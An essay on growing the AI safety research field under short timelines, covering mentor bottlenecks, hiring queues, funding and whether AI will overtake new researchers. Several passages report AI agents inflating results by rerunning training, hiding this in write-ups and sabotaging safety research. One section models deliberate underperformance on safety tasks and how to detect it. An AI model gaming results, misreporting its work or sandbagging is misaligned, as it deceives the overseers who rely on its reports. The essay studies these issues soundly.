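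Stephen McAleese argued that Gleave had overstated how much safety research students give up by doing a PhD, because they spend most of their time on research and can choose safety topics. Suppose a student's research during the PhD is worth half as much as what they could have done elsewhere. With a median timeline of two years, their later research would then need to be 3.3 times as good to justify the PhD, instead of 5.7 times, and a threefold improvement would be enough with any median longer than about 2.2 years. This is a strong argument for choosing a safety topic from the first year.

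I find the threefold improvement hard to believe as an average. Some people do much better research than others, but that doesn't mean training can turn a typical researcher into one of the best. If top PhD programmes admit people who were already likely to succeed, their graduates will look exceptional even if the programmes taught them little. Measuring the effect of a PhD would require comparing graduates with equally promising people who took another route, and nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

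### Do papers attract better people?

People who follow up a technical paper have shown that they can understand it, see what is missing and design an experiment, whereas joining a student group mainly shows interest. Research-led growth should therefore attract recruits who are closer to being ready to do research, which matters more as timelines shorten. Outreach can make up some of the difference if it leads people to programmes such as MATS, which test applicants' skills later.

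However, papers also influence what recruits work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that the field rewards people for working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth compares this to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including when its sensors may be giving false readings. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge find the right answer. He produces some simple but tangible results, so he feels he is making progress and funders keep paying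 him. Across a whole field, this leaves mostly people like Bob, even if Alice's problem is much more important, because results are far easier to measure than their effect on humanity's survival.

Wentworth thinks newcomers also avoid hard problems without properly trying them. They see no way to begin, so they turn to something easier and then find a reason why it is useful. People with enough technical skill are less likely to do this because they can see where to start.

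Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruism student groups for the shortage of such people. These groups have brought in "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools", but progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. The qualification itself doesn't matter, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree. But after trying to train people, Wentworth concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study.

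If that is right, a field with short timelines has to find people who have already done those years of study, as in the suggestion to recruit people with PhDs. Wentworth recommends physicists in particular, and wants them to form a community mostly separate from the present field so that they don't drift towards its easier problems. This would be slower than it sounds, because researchers tend to lose most of their advantage when they move to a distant subject, as physicists entering AI safety would, and a separate community would have to find its own mentors and funding.

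Wentworth's criticism of student groups seems to favour research-led growth, but the story of Alice and Bob shows a problem with growing the field that way. Bob publishes results that others can build on, while Alice publishes nothing, so papers will attract far more people to Bob's problem than to Alice's, and those people may be very able. Research on emergent misalignment grew quickly partly because a researcher could contribute with one rented chip. The topic may still be important, but an equally important problem with no cheap experiments would have attracted fewer people.

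LessWrong reviewers later disagreed about how much of the essay was true. One wrote that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, since people should work on problems where they can make progress. The reviewer said Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS fellows, and that most of the essay was a complaint about other researchers' taste by someone who prefers physics-like approaches. The reviewer also cited Gao's reply that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway, so it would be unusual if alignment were different. Even people connected with ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth praised, were split.

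A more favourable reviewer found the accounts of student recruitment and of avoiding hard problems insightful, but thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste could do great alignment work without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

Most of this disagreement is about whether the field's popular topics are useful. Wentworth assumes an answer in the essay and defends it elsewhere. If the topics are useful, papers do little harm by attracting people to them. If they aren't, recruiting better people will achieve little unless funders and employers also change what they reward. A funder could do this by paying for a year of work on a hard problem whether or not it produces a paper, though it would then be harder to tell a researcher like Alice from one who wasn't very good.

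We don't have direct evidence on whether papers or outreach bring in better researchers. MATS could easily collect some by asking new fellows what first drew them to AI safety, then comparing the mentor ratings of those who named a paper with those of fellows who named a student group or a course. It would also need to record each fellow's prior research experience, since people who respond to papers have probably done more research already.

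## How many newcomers can the field take in at once?

A fellowship can turn a skilled applicant into a useful researcher within months, but newcomers also need supervisors and employers, who usually come from the existing field. If transformative AI is only two or three years away, the field can't train many more people than its present researchers are willing to supervise, however many apply.

### Where mentors come from

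Suppose the field has 100 mentors, and each takes on three newcomers a year. A third of the newcomers become mentors after three years, and nobody leaves.

| Year | Mentors | Newcomers that year | Total newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| 4 | 200 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 300 | 900 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,200 | 3,600 |

In two years, the field takes in 600 newcomers, none of whom becomes a mentor in that time. In six years, it takes in 3,600, compared with 1,800 if none of them had become mentors. Growth therefore compounds only if the time left is longer than the time a newcomer needs to become a mentor.

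These numbers are invented, and changing them changes the result a lot. If it takes five years to become a mentor, which is Gleave's estimate for a research lead, the field takes in only 2,100 newcomers over six years. The assumption that a third of newcomers become mentors is also generous, because the number of mentors would eventually grow by 47% a year, more than twice the 21% estimated for the technical field. If only one in ten became a mentor, the number of mentors would eventually grow by about 21% a year, and the field would take in 2,340 newcomers over six years.

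Some recruits could supervise others much sooner. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, writes in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that 12 of the 90 fellows in summer 2024 had finished a PhD and 11 more were working on one. He says that 115 people applied to be mentors for summer 2025. MATS chooses among applicants with help from anonymous advisers, so it may have more trouble finding mentors it rates highly than finding people willing to mentor.

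Kidd has also tried to estimate how many people the field needs. Kidd started from the Apollo programme, estimating that it employed 90,000 scientists and engineers for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. If AI tools made each safety researcher 30 times as productive and the field had three years to finish, it would need 9,000 people to match that effort, 15 times its technical headcount in 2025. Growing at 21% a year, the field would take 14 years to reach that size, and even at 47% it would take seven.

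Shlegeris replied that the calculation was "a bit too wacky to be that informative", partly because it combined forecasts that didn't fit together and partly because there was little reason to think aligning AI would take as much work as reaching the moon. I agree that the figure of 9,000 means very little. Garrett Baker objected, more usefully, that any calculation like this will imply that the field should grow more unless it separates work people can do in parallel from work they must do in sequence. If the field is short of sequential work, it should accept slower growth in return for people who are better at that work.

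### The queue for jobs

Jobs can be even harder to get than a place at MATS, which accepts about one applicant in 18. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post.

That figure comes from 25 interviews published on the EA Forum this year. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, and seven were with organisation leaders and people who work on hiring. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and communications. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change.

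Some posts stay empty for months despite the number of applicants. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance, but some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If the median arrival time for transformative AI is two years, there is about a 21% chance that it arrives during those eight months. To make up for that risk, the person finally hired would have to be about 26% better than someone the employer could have hired at once.

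Employers do have reasons to be careful. Some applicants use AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the advertisement that they can't discuss the experience listed there. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Small organisations also find it hard to assess an unfamiliar career. Several employers asked which events applicants had attended and which programmes they had completed, which mostly shows whether someone already belongs to the community.

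The selection process also wastes a lot of applicants' time. The interviewers estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours on an application, the unsuccessful ones spend a total of 1,996 hours. Even if nine in ten use AI to complete the application, the rest still spend about 200 hours in total. Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep trying, and five had started projects of their own.

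These interviews probably exaggerate the problem. Most of the professionals got in touch after reading an earlier article by the same people about how hard it is to enter the field, so frustrated applicants were more likely to take part. The professionals were also mostly looking for work in operations, policy or management, where a shortage of research mentors matters less.

For that earlier article, the same team had spoken to people at AI safety organisations about these roles. Several said there were plenty of keen junior applicants but too few senior people experienced in management, operations or policy. They thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks. If so, hiring such people is one of the fastest ways to expand. A commenter who used to run a regional AI safety group doubted this, because few newcomers get the individual mentoring it would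 take. The leader of one small research organisation saw no shortage, having just filled a post through a referral.

Technical researchers seem to face a similar queue. In January 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd, discussed why the field is still hard to enter when many organisations are hiring. The host, who has donated to MATS and takes its advertising, said applicants to the fellowship practically need to have research to show already. MATS distinguishes between "connectors", who define new research agendas, "iterators", who develop them through experiments, and "amplifiers", who help teams grow. Iterators have been in the greatest demand, but that is starting to change as organisations get bigger and AI coding tools make the engineering easier. A programme that trained more iterators because employers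 wanted them two years ago might only lengthen the queue.

MATS tries to track such changes. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior figures about what safety teams needed, because they thought the field had become too large to rely on a few people's intuitions.

The number of jobs isn't fixed, because recruits sometimes create them. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) named three alumni who had started teams or organisations that hired other people, including Apollo Research. When Apollo was new, it said that far more candidates met a reasonable standard than it could hire, and that the surplus could probably staff a handful of new organisations. Those organisations would need founders, though, and *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the movements behind AI safety grew up among academics and individual technical contributors,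 so they admire original research more than building organisations and managing people. If that is right, a few good founders could do more to reduce the number of candidates waiting for jobs than another large group of junior researchers.

### Will money make people scarcer?

The field may soon have much more money. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, pointed out that many Anthropic employees are sympathetic to effective altruism and could become rich if the company goes public. At the $300 billion valuation under discussion at the time, they could give billions. The median date for the public offering on a prediction market was June 2027. Many of Anthropic's founders and early employees have also pledged to donate a significant part of their shares.

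Kaufman concluded that donors with similar aims should give sooner, because their money would do less good once these new donors arrived. A commenter on Bergal's essay went further and argued that if money becomes plentiful, the shortage will be of good people and good projects to fund. Field-building produces both but takes time, so the field should start field-building before the money comes.

I think this is right about mentors, since money can't give someone three years of experience in one year. But funders can also pay for jobs for people who are already waiting for them, or persuade senior machine learning researchers to switch to safety, and both are quicker than recruiting students. If the new donations don't arrive until the second half of 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, there may be almost no time left to use them to train anyone.

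### Do newcomers make research worse?

Some people think that rapid growth would slow research down even if the field had enough jobs. The most detailed version of this argument is a long comment on the EA Forum, apparently from 2022. It was a reply to a post that said only about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety and the field probably needed tens of thousands.

The commenter doubted that adding people solves difficult problems, arguing that a company with a hard technical problem gives it to its best staff and supports them well instead of assigning 10,000 people to it. The commenter also said that many of the people most likely to make progress on alignment were already busy dealing with newcomers. Top researchers often told the commenter that their working environment had got worse as people who understood the problem less joined, though not all of them said so.

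The second part of the argument was about conformity. Members of a large community worry more about damaging its reputation, so they discourage one another from taking risks. They also need a way to judge each other's work, and a crowd of 10,000 would probably settle on a measure that had little to do with progress, as psychologists did with statistical significance. The commenter compared this with the COVID-19 pandemic. More countries and scientists could try something new than in any earlier pandemic, but most governments adopted similar policies and none allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines.

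The post's author replied that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of small organisations, or alone, and each person would deal with no more colleagues than before. More people should also mean more research agendas, and so a better chance that one of them is right. The author found it very hard to believe that 150 was the ideal number.

The commenter thought small organisations wouldn't help much, because most people who start alignment research want guidance and a community and so end up following one another anyway. Start-ups can use profit as a rough measure of success, but alignment researchers have nothing similar.

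The two also disagreed about whether growth had already reduced innovation. When the author pointed to a large number of new research groups, the commenter said nearly all of them were working on agendas at least five years old. The author suggested other explanations. Newcomers might be too modest to propose an agenda, or might find it easier to join an existing one. The experienced people the commenter had spoken to might also have become so pessimistic about alignment in general that every new idea looked bad to them.

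Other sciences provide some evidence of conformity. In fields that publish very many papers each year, already famous papers get a disproportionate share of citations, and new papers are less likely to disrupt existing work. But this is a correlation, and AI safety is still a small field. The commenter's claim about new agendas also looks weaker now than in 2022, because tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of scheming have become regular topics. However, the rush to follow up on the emergent misalignment paper is the kind of herding the commenter expected.

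The claim about researchers' time seems stronger to me, because it doesn't depend on how people in large groups behave. Answering newcomers' questions leaves researchers less time for research, and the best researchers get the most questions. A well-run programme can reduce the burden by screening applicants and giving newcomers other people to learn from. According to Kidd, MATS fellows spent far more time with each other than with their mentors.

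MATS has also tried to stop fellows from simply adopting their mentors' opinions. In 2023 it required each fellow, one month into the in-person programme, to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. It also mixed people with different mentors in housing and discussion groups, and several fellows changed mentors during the programme. One reader thought MATS was worrying about the wrong thing, because newcomers bring poor ideas into the field partly by learning from other beginners instead of experienced people. This reader thought newcomers should defer more at first and that the field needs more mentors who want to teach.

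### Recruits who make AI more capable

Recruiting is more likely to shorten timelines if there are too few safety jobs, because people who can't find one may use their training in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

Kidd gave several reasons for thinking that MATS adds little to this problem. In 2023 the median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so most would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly to people who already cared about AI safety and paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd also judged that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety has more easy discoveries left.

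A reader replied that such precautions had become pointless, since everyone looking for money or status already knew about AI. MATS agreed that it was unlikely to add to the hype and had begun to advertise more widely. But it still selected people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, because the chance to work with scientists at leading AI companies would also attract people who didn't share that goal.

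MATS's figures on what alumni do next have become less reassuring. In its 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents were working on capabilities. Including two alumni whom MATS had left out would have made it 3 out of 74, or 4%, though Kidd thought that figure would be misleading. This year, in a reply to a comment on Bergal's essay, MATS gave a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job, based on longer-run career data. If 75% of alumni work in safety or security, that ratio would mean about 9% work in capabilities. Alumni who had gone into capabilities may also have been less willing to answer the 2024 survey.

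With eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit, MATS does more harm than good only if the average capabilities recruit does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit does good. According to the same reply, one new safety researcher may make up for perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers, or possibly ten. Nobody has measured this, but most capabilities recruits join companies that already employ many similar people, so I doubt that many of them do eight times as much harm as a safety recruit does good.

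A few cases could still be very harmful, whatever the average is. Someone who founds a leading AI company may speed up AI development more than hundreds of ordinary employees do, which is why critics of field-building bring up the origins of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

We also can't infer the effect of someone's work from their job title. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the last decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result. On this view, "pragmatic" alignment work helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety. If that is right, some of the eight alumni in safety jobs should be counted on the other side of the ratio.

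One commenter on Bergal's essay would judge each programme by where it sends people. In the commenter's view, a programme does harm if it mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and does good if it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A funder could apply this test by looking at where alumni work and what their employers reward. The test would count against programmes that mainly supply safety teams at AI companies, though some people consider those teams the most useful places to be.

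### Researchers as recruiters

Greenblatt, who wants researchers to spend more of their time on field-building, also thinks research and field-building complement each other. The mentor example suggests why researchers' help matters more when time is short. No newcomer becomes a mentor within two years, so only people already in the field can increase the number it takes in. If each of the 100 mentors took on four newcomers a year instead of three, the two-year total would rise from 600 to 800. If another 50 researchers became mentors and each took on three a year, it would rise to 900.

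Whether this is worth the lost research depends on how much time each newcomer takes. Suppose each takes a tenth of a mentor's year, one in five wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, and newcomers are half as good as their mentors and become useful after nine months. If the median arrival time for transformative AI is two years, each newcomer adds an average of 0.22 of a mentor's year, about twice the time spent supervising them. If the median is one year, each adds 0.09, slightly less than the time spent. Again, these numbers are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, Greenblatt's advice probably holds for most timelines, though not the very shortest.

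Mentors may also lose less research than this assumes, because newcomers can help with it. Nanda supervised Turner and Soligo at MATS, for example, and they produced a study of emergent misalignment that he might not have had time to do alone. This works best when a mentor has more good ideas than time to test them. A mentor with few ideas has little to offer a newcomer, so a field that moved its best researchers entirely into training would eventually run short of worthwhile projects for trainees.

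Researchers can start a programme without giving up their jobs. Bergal notes that full-time students at Stanford started MATS, and that many successful workshops began as side projects. Those who leave research to found a programme take a bigger risk, and some worry that they couldn't return if it failed. One commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that funders promise founders up to five years of modest income if the project fails and they can't find another decent job. The commenter expected this to cost very little, since most people good enough to receive the offer would find work within a few months.

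## Will new recruits still be useful once AI does the research?

After AI systems take over most experiments, new recruits can stay useful mainly if they can choose good questions and check the answers. In tests from the past six months, AI agents did the engineering for research projects but made poor decisions about what to do next. Newcomers often lack judgement too, so these tests don't show that someone who joins the field now will stay ahead of AI for long.

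A researcher may therefore stop being useful before transformative AI arrives. AI could become better than a typical fellow at safety research years before companies put it to use across the economy. It would probably overtake weaker researchers before stronger ones, so two people who join on the same day may stay useful for different lengths of time.

### The case for giving up on beginners

A commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who take up AI safety over the coming year will be below "intelligence escape velocity", meaning that even as they improve, they will always lag behind the best AI systems in research ability. The other half would presumably be ahead only briefly, since the commenter expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028. The commenter would therefore already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment, which would include introductory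 courses and most student groups.

Researchers who are less skilled than a colleague are usually still useful because the colleague's time is limited. Most interpretability researchers are less skilled than Neel Nanda, for example, but he can't do all the work himself. A company can, however, run thousands of copies of an AI model. Someone who is worse than the model at everything is therefore worth employing only if they cost less than another copy or catch mistakes that all the copies make.

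If the commenter is right, the quality of recruits matters more than it would if transformative AI were the only deadline. Suppose two recruits become useful in mid-2027, and one is twice as good as the other. AI overtakes the weaker recruit at the start of 2028 and the stronger one a year later. The weaker recruit does half a year of useful work, while the stronger one does a year and a half at twice the rate, which is six times as much. These dates are invented, and the commenter's figure of one half more or less is too, but any model in which AI overtakes weaker researchers first will favour strong recruits in this way.

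### The replies

Another commenter objected that AI also helps people learn, and that field-building attracts some of the smartest people, who will already have used the models to improve themselves. This would shorten training, which helps on any timeline. But shorter training doesn't fully answer the argument, because a recruit stays useful only while a person working with AI does better research than AI working alone.

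The same commenter thinks very little of the field's impact comes from research. In their view, most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and how the world might reduce the risk, and some comes from building tools that could help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. It was later conceded in the discussion that the escape velocity argument applies much less to policy and communications.

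That concession seems right. AI may soon write better briefings than a policy researcher can, but a minister still has to decide whom to believe, and people hold the votes and the legal powers. However, this does little to strengthen the case for research-led growth, because papers attract people who want to do research, the part of the field's work that AI threatens most directly.

Another participant argued that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle even if their eventual impact lies elsewhere, because mentors and collaborators gain nothing from working with them. The discussion also included a warning that people who know little about AI safety might end up managing a group of AI agents, a job another agent could soon do instead.

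### Two tests of AI researchers

How soon AI will overtake recruits depends on how well it does research without a person directing it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web, where the papers' findings weren't available. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

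The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. But they tested those directions on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

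The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats and continued.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task, could also have caused the failures. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, and nearly all the failures recurred. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. According to R&D World, a trade publication, it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused.

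Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test with a numerical target, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

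Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Ignoring how much Sol's method slowed training raises the figure to 35%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models claimed to have done better. They had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look useful, and the transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

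Knowing the human method in advance didn't enable the models to match it. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper in training and got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

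### Newer results

METR published another set of tests on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of AI safety work, so the result on that task is more relevant to safety recruits than a test of training methods is.

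Models are improving much faster where a computer can check the answer. In METR's original results, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, task length would more than triple in the seven months between applying to MATS and finishing the main fellowship. Agents have also beaten human results in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts at one version of the contest with 18 models. It doubts that methods developed this way would necessarily work in real training.

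Ordinary research work seems to fall somewhere between the two. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered the question of whether AI could do their jobs with "not yet". Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that all five models missed the target in another recent benchmark, which gave agents 12 hours to design and run their own experiments.

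Reports from inside AI companies sound more dramatic. Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR also estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

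These findings can all be true. If engineering takes up most of a researcher's week, automating it can double the pace of research while people still choose the projects. A small share of the decisions can also matter a lot. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agents dropped their ambitious targets in the first ten hours, which shaped the rest of a six-day project.

### Would a newcomer do better?

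The tests don't show how AI compares with new recruits, because they compare it with more experienced people. The people who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, and experienced researchers developed the human training method. A new fellow with six days and $3,000 might also choose poor data, ignore a reviewer and give up on the hard part. Nobody seems to have given newcomers the same tasks.

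MATS could do this fairly cheaply. It could give a few fellows and a few agents the same time and budget to answer the central question of a mentor's unpublished paper, then have the mentor grade the results without knowing who wrote them. A third group of fellows could use agents as assistants. If that group did no better than the agents alone, the escape velocity argument would already apply to those fellows on projects of this length.

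Cost also matters while people and AI are close in ability. At $3,000 for six days, one agent would cost about $180,000 a year, not counting the chips for its experiments. In its cost-effectiveness models, CAIS assumed $50,000 a year for a PhD student and $500,000 for a scientist. A PhD student who is somewhat worse than the agent could therefore still be good value, though this will change if capable models become cheaper to run.

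Newcomers' value may also rise before it collapses. As long as AI does the coding and people make the important choices, better AI lets each person test more ideas. AI might double a recruit's productivity next year and make them redundant the year after. That makes nine months of training more attractive than short timelines alone would suggest, and five years of training much less attractive.

### Who checks the AI's work?

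Even if AI does most safety research, someone has to decide whether to believe the results. Epoch's experience suggests this could take a lot of work. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on open scientific problems, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described.

A model might also do worse work on safety research than it could, without saying so. In the Anthropic experiment that Evans described, a Claude model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then tried to sabotage safety research. Deliberately poor work could be harder to spot than inflated results, because researchers expect many attempts to fail anyway.

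Suppose a team gives a model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing (these numbers are invented).

If that gap held for safety research in general, the same amount of AI labour would get 1.6 times as much done on capabilities as on safety. People who do safety research without holding back would then stay useful for longer than people who do capabilities research. The model's developer might be able to remove the problem through training, but only after noticing it.

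A person reading a single failed attempt would be unlikely to detect the difference. In this example, the model fails 84% of the items even under the capabilities framing, so one more failure doesn't show that the framing mattered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the 5% significance level, a team would need about 500 graded items under each framing, assuming the items are independent. A few people who can design matched tasks and grade them automatically could do this, while a large group of reviewers who each read one project could miss the difference.

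Checking whether individual results are correct takes many more people. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading their agents' papers in depth required experts on the question and took days. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents, each producing a paper every six days, and an expert needs two days to check each paper. The agents would write about 61,000 papers a year. Checking them all would take about 550 full-time experts, nearly as many people as the whole technical field had in September 2025.

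No organisation would check everything so carefully. If it checked a tenth of the papers, it would need only 55 people, and they would still notice any common bad habit. If agents inflated their results in 5% of papers, the sample would contain about 300 examples. But the reviewers would have only a one in ten chance of checking any particular paper, which is too low for a result that a company relies on to decide whether a model is safe to release. People would have to check those results every time.

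How senior the checkers need to be depends on the fault. A careful junior researcher could find Fable 5's repeated training runs by reading the logs. Noticing that a model has abandoned a working solution takes someone who knows the problem well. Deciding that a whole project is heading in the wrong direction takes still more experience, and AI reviewers are less able to replace people there. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the faults, but the agents still failed to start again when they should have.

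The most experienced checkers are also the people newcomers need as mentors. If supervising a newcomer takes a tenth of a mentor's year, as in the earlier example, that is about 22 working days, enough time for 11 two-day reviews. A newcomer who learns to review papers to the same standard would make up for that time with about a month of reviewing. One who never reaches that standard would make the shortage worse, because the mentor could have spent the time checking AI's work.

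### Which skills keep their value?

Recruiters need different people depending on how far AI gets and how soon.

| Assumption | Skills that keep their value | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the engineering, but people choose the directions into the 2030s | Research judgement, experiment design, mentoring | More future research leads and fewer engineers, including promising students |
| AI overtakes most newcomers by about 2028 but can't check its own work reliably | Replicating results, reading logs, designing tests for hidden underperformance | Up to several hundred checkers, mostly experienced researchers who can start within months |
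| AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything by 2028, including checking | Legal authority, public trust, knowing how institutions make decisions | Very few new researchers, and more people who already have influence over companies or governments |

The engineers and "iterators" who have been in greatest demand at safety organisations look most at risk in all three cases, because AI is best at their work. People who can only run experiments that a mentor has designed will probably lose their advantage first. A physicist or statistician with years of research experience could be a better recruit even if they write worse code, because they already know how experiments go wrong and agents can write the code.

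On the first assumption, a long training can still be worthwhile, but it should give students practice at choosing problems and recognising failure. A PhD spent mostly on implementing a supervisor's ideas would prepare someone for the part of the job that AI is taking over. Groups that recruit through their papers could also publish their failed approaches and why they abandoned them, so that newcomers can see the decisions that finished papers usually leave out.

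The second assumption best fits this autumn's tests, though it could be out of date within months. It supports a larger headcount than might be expected if AI does most of the research, but only if the recruits can check work that they couldn't have produced as quickly themselves. Recruitment has to be fast, because an organisation needs its checkers in place before it starts to rely on AI's results. Machine learning researchers outside the field are the obvious candidates, because they can already tell when a baseline is too weak or a result is probably noise. They would mainly have to learn what safety researchers are trying to find out.

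If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the third assumption could come true soon after. Few people who start training now would then have long to use their training. A safety researcher might do more good by explaining the evidence to the officials and executives who will decide how much to rely on AI, while people are still better than AI at interpreting it.

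## How should effort be split when the arrival date is uncertain?

If transformative AI could arrive in two years but also take ten or more, the field should put most of its recruiting effort into people who can be useful soon, and some into people who will take longer. Planning around a single date in between leaves too little for the slower recruits. In the example below, a funder who thinks the two cases are equally likely should spend about 29% of a recruiting budget on slower recruits, while a funder who plans only around the median date would spend 16%.

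### Ord's case for slow work

Ord argues for long projects in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a much narrower range.

Ord's main example is his own choice about whether to write another book. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought AI was too close for that. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and reach readers. But he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at only about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

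Research-led growth resembles the work that Ord lists as able to bring large benefits after some years, including founding a research field, foundational research, completing a PhD and training promising students. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to bring benefits, he guesses that about half the time it will still be their best option after allowing for timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best. He concludes that people working on transformative AI are "likely underrating" work that needs five or more years.

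One of Ord's examples of a large payoff is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate more of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, but reaching that size took 17 years, and his own median arrival date is only 12 years away.

Ord also values direct work, which he thinks is probably more neglected now than it will be later. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for AI arriving early, but suspects that the AI safety community already does a lot and may even be betting on an early arrival. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the Forethought essay disagreed, arguing that the community does too much alignment research, which is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon, and too little to lengthen timelines.

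### How far do the new forecasts weaken it?

Ord wrote before METR's November report on Anthropic, and one of his example forecasts has since risen considerably. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had given a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, give a 35% to 65% chance of almost the same milestone before 2028.

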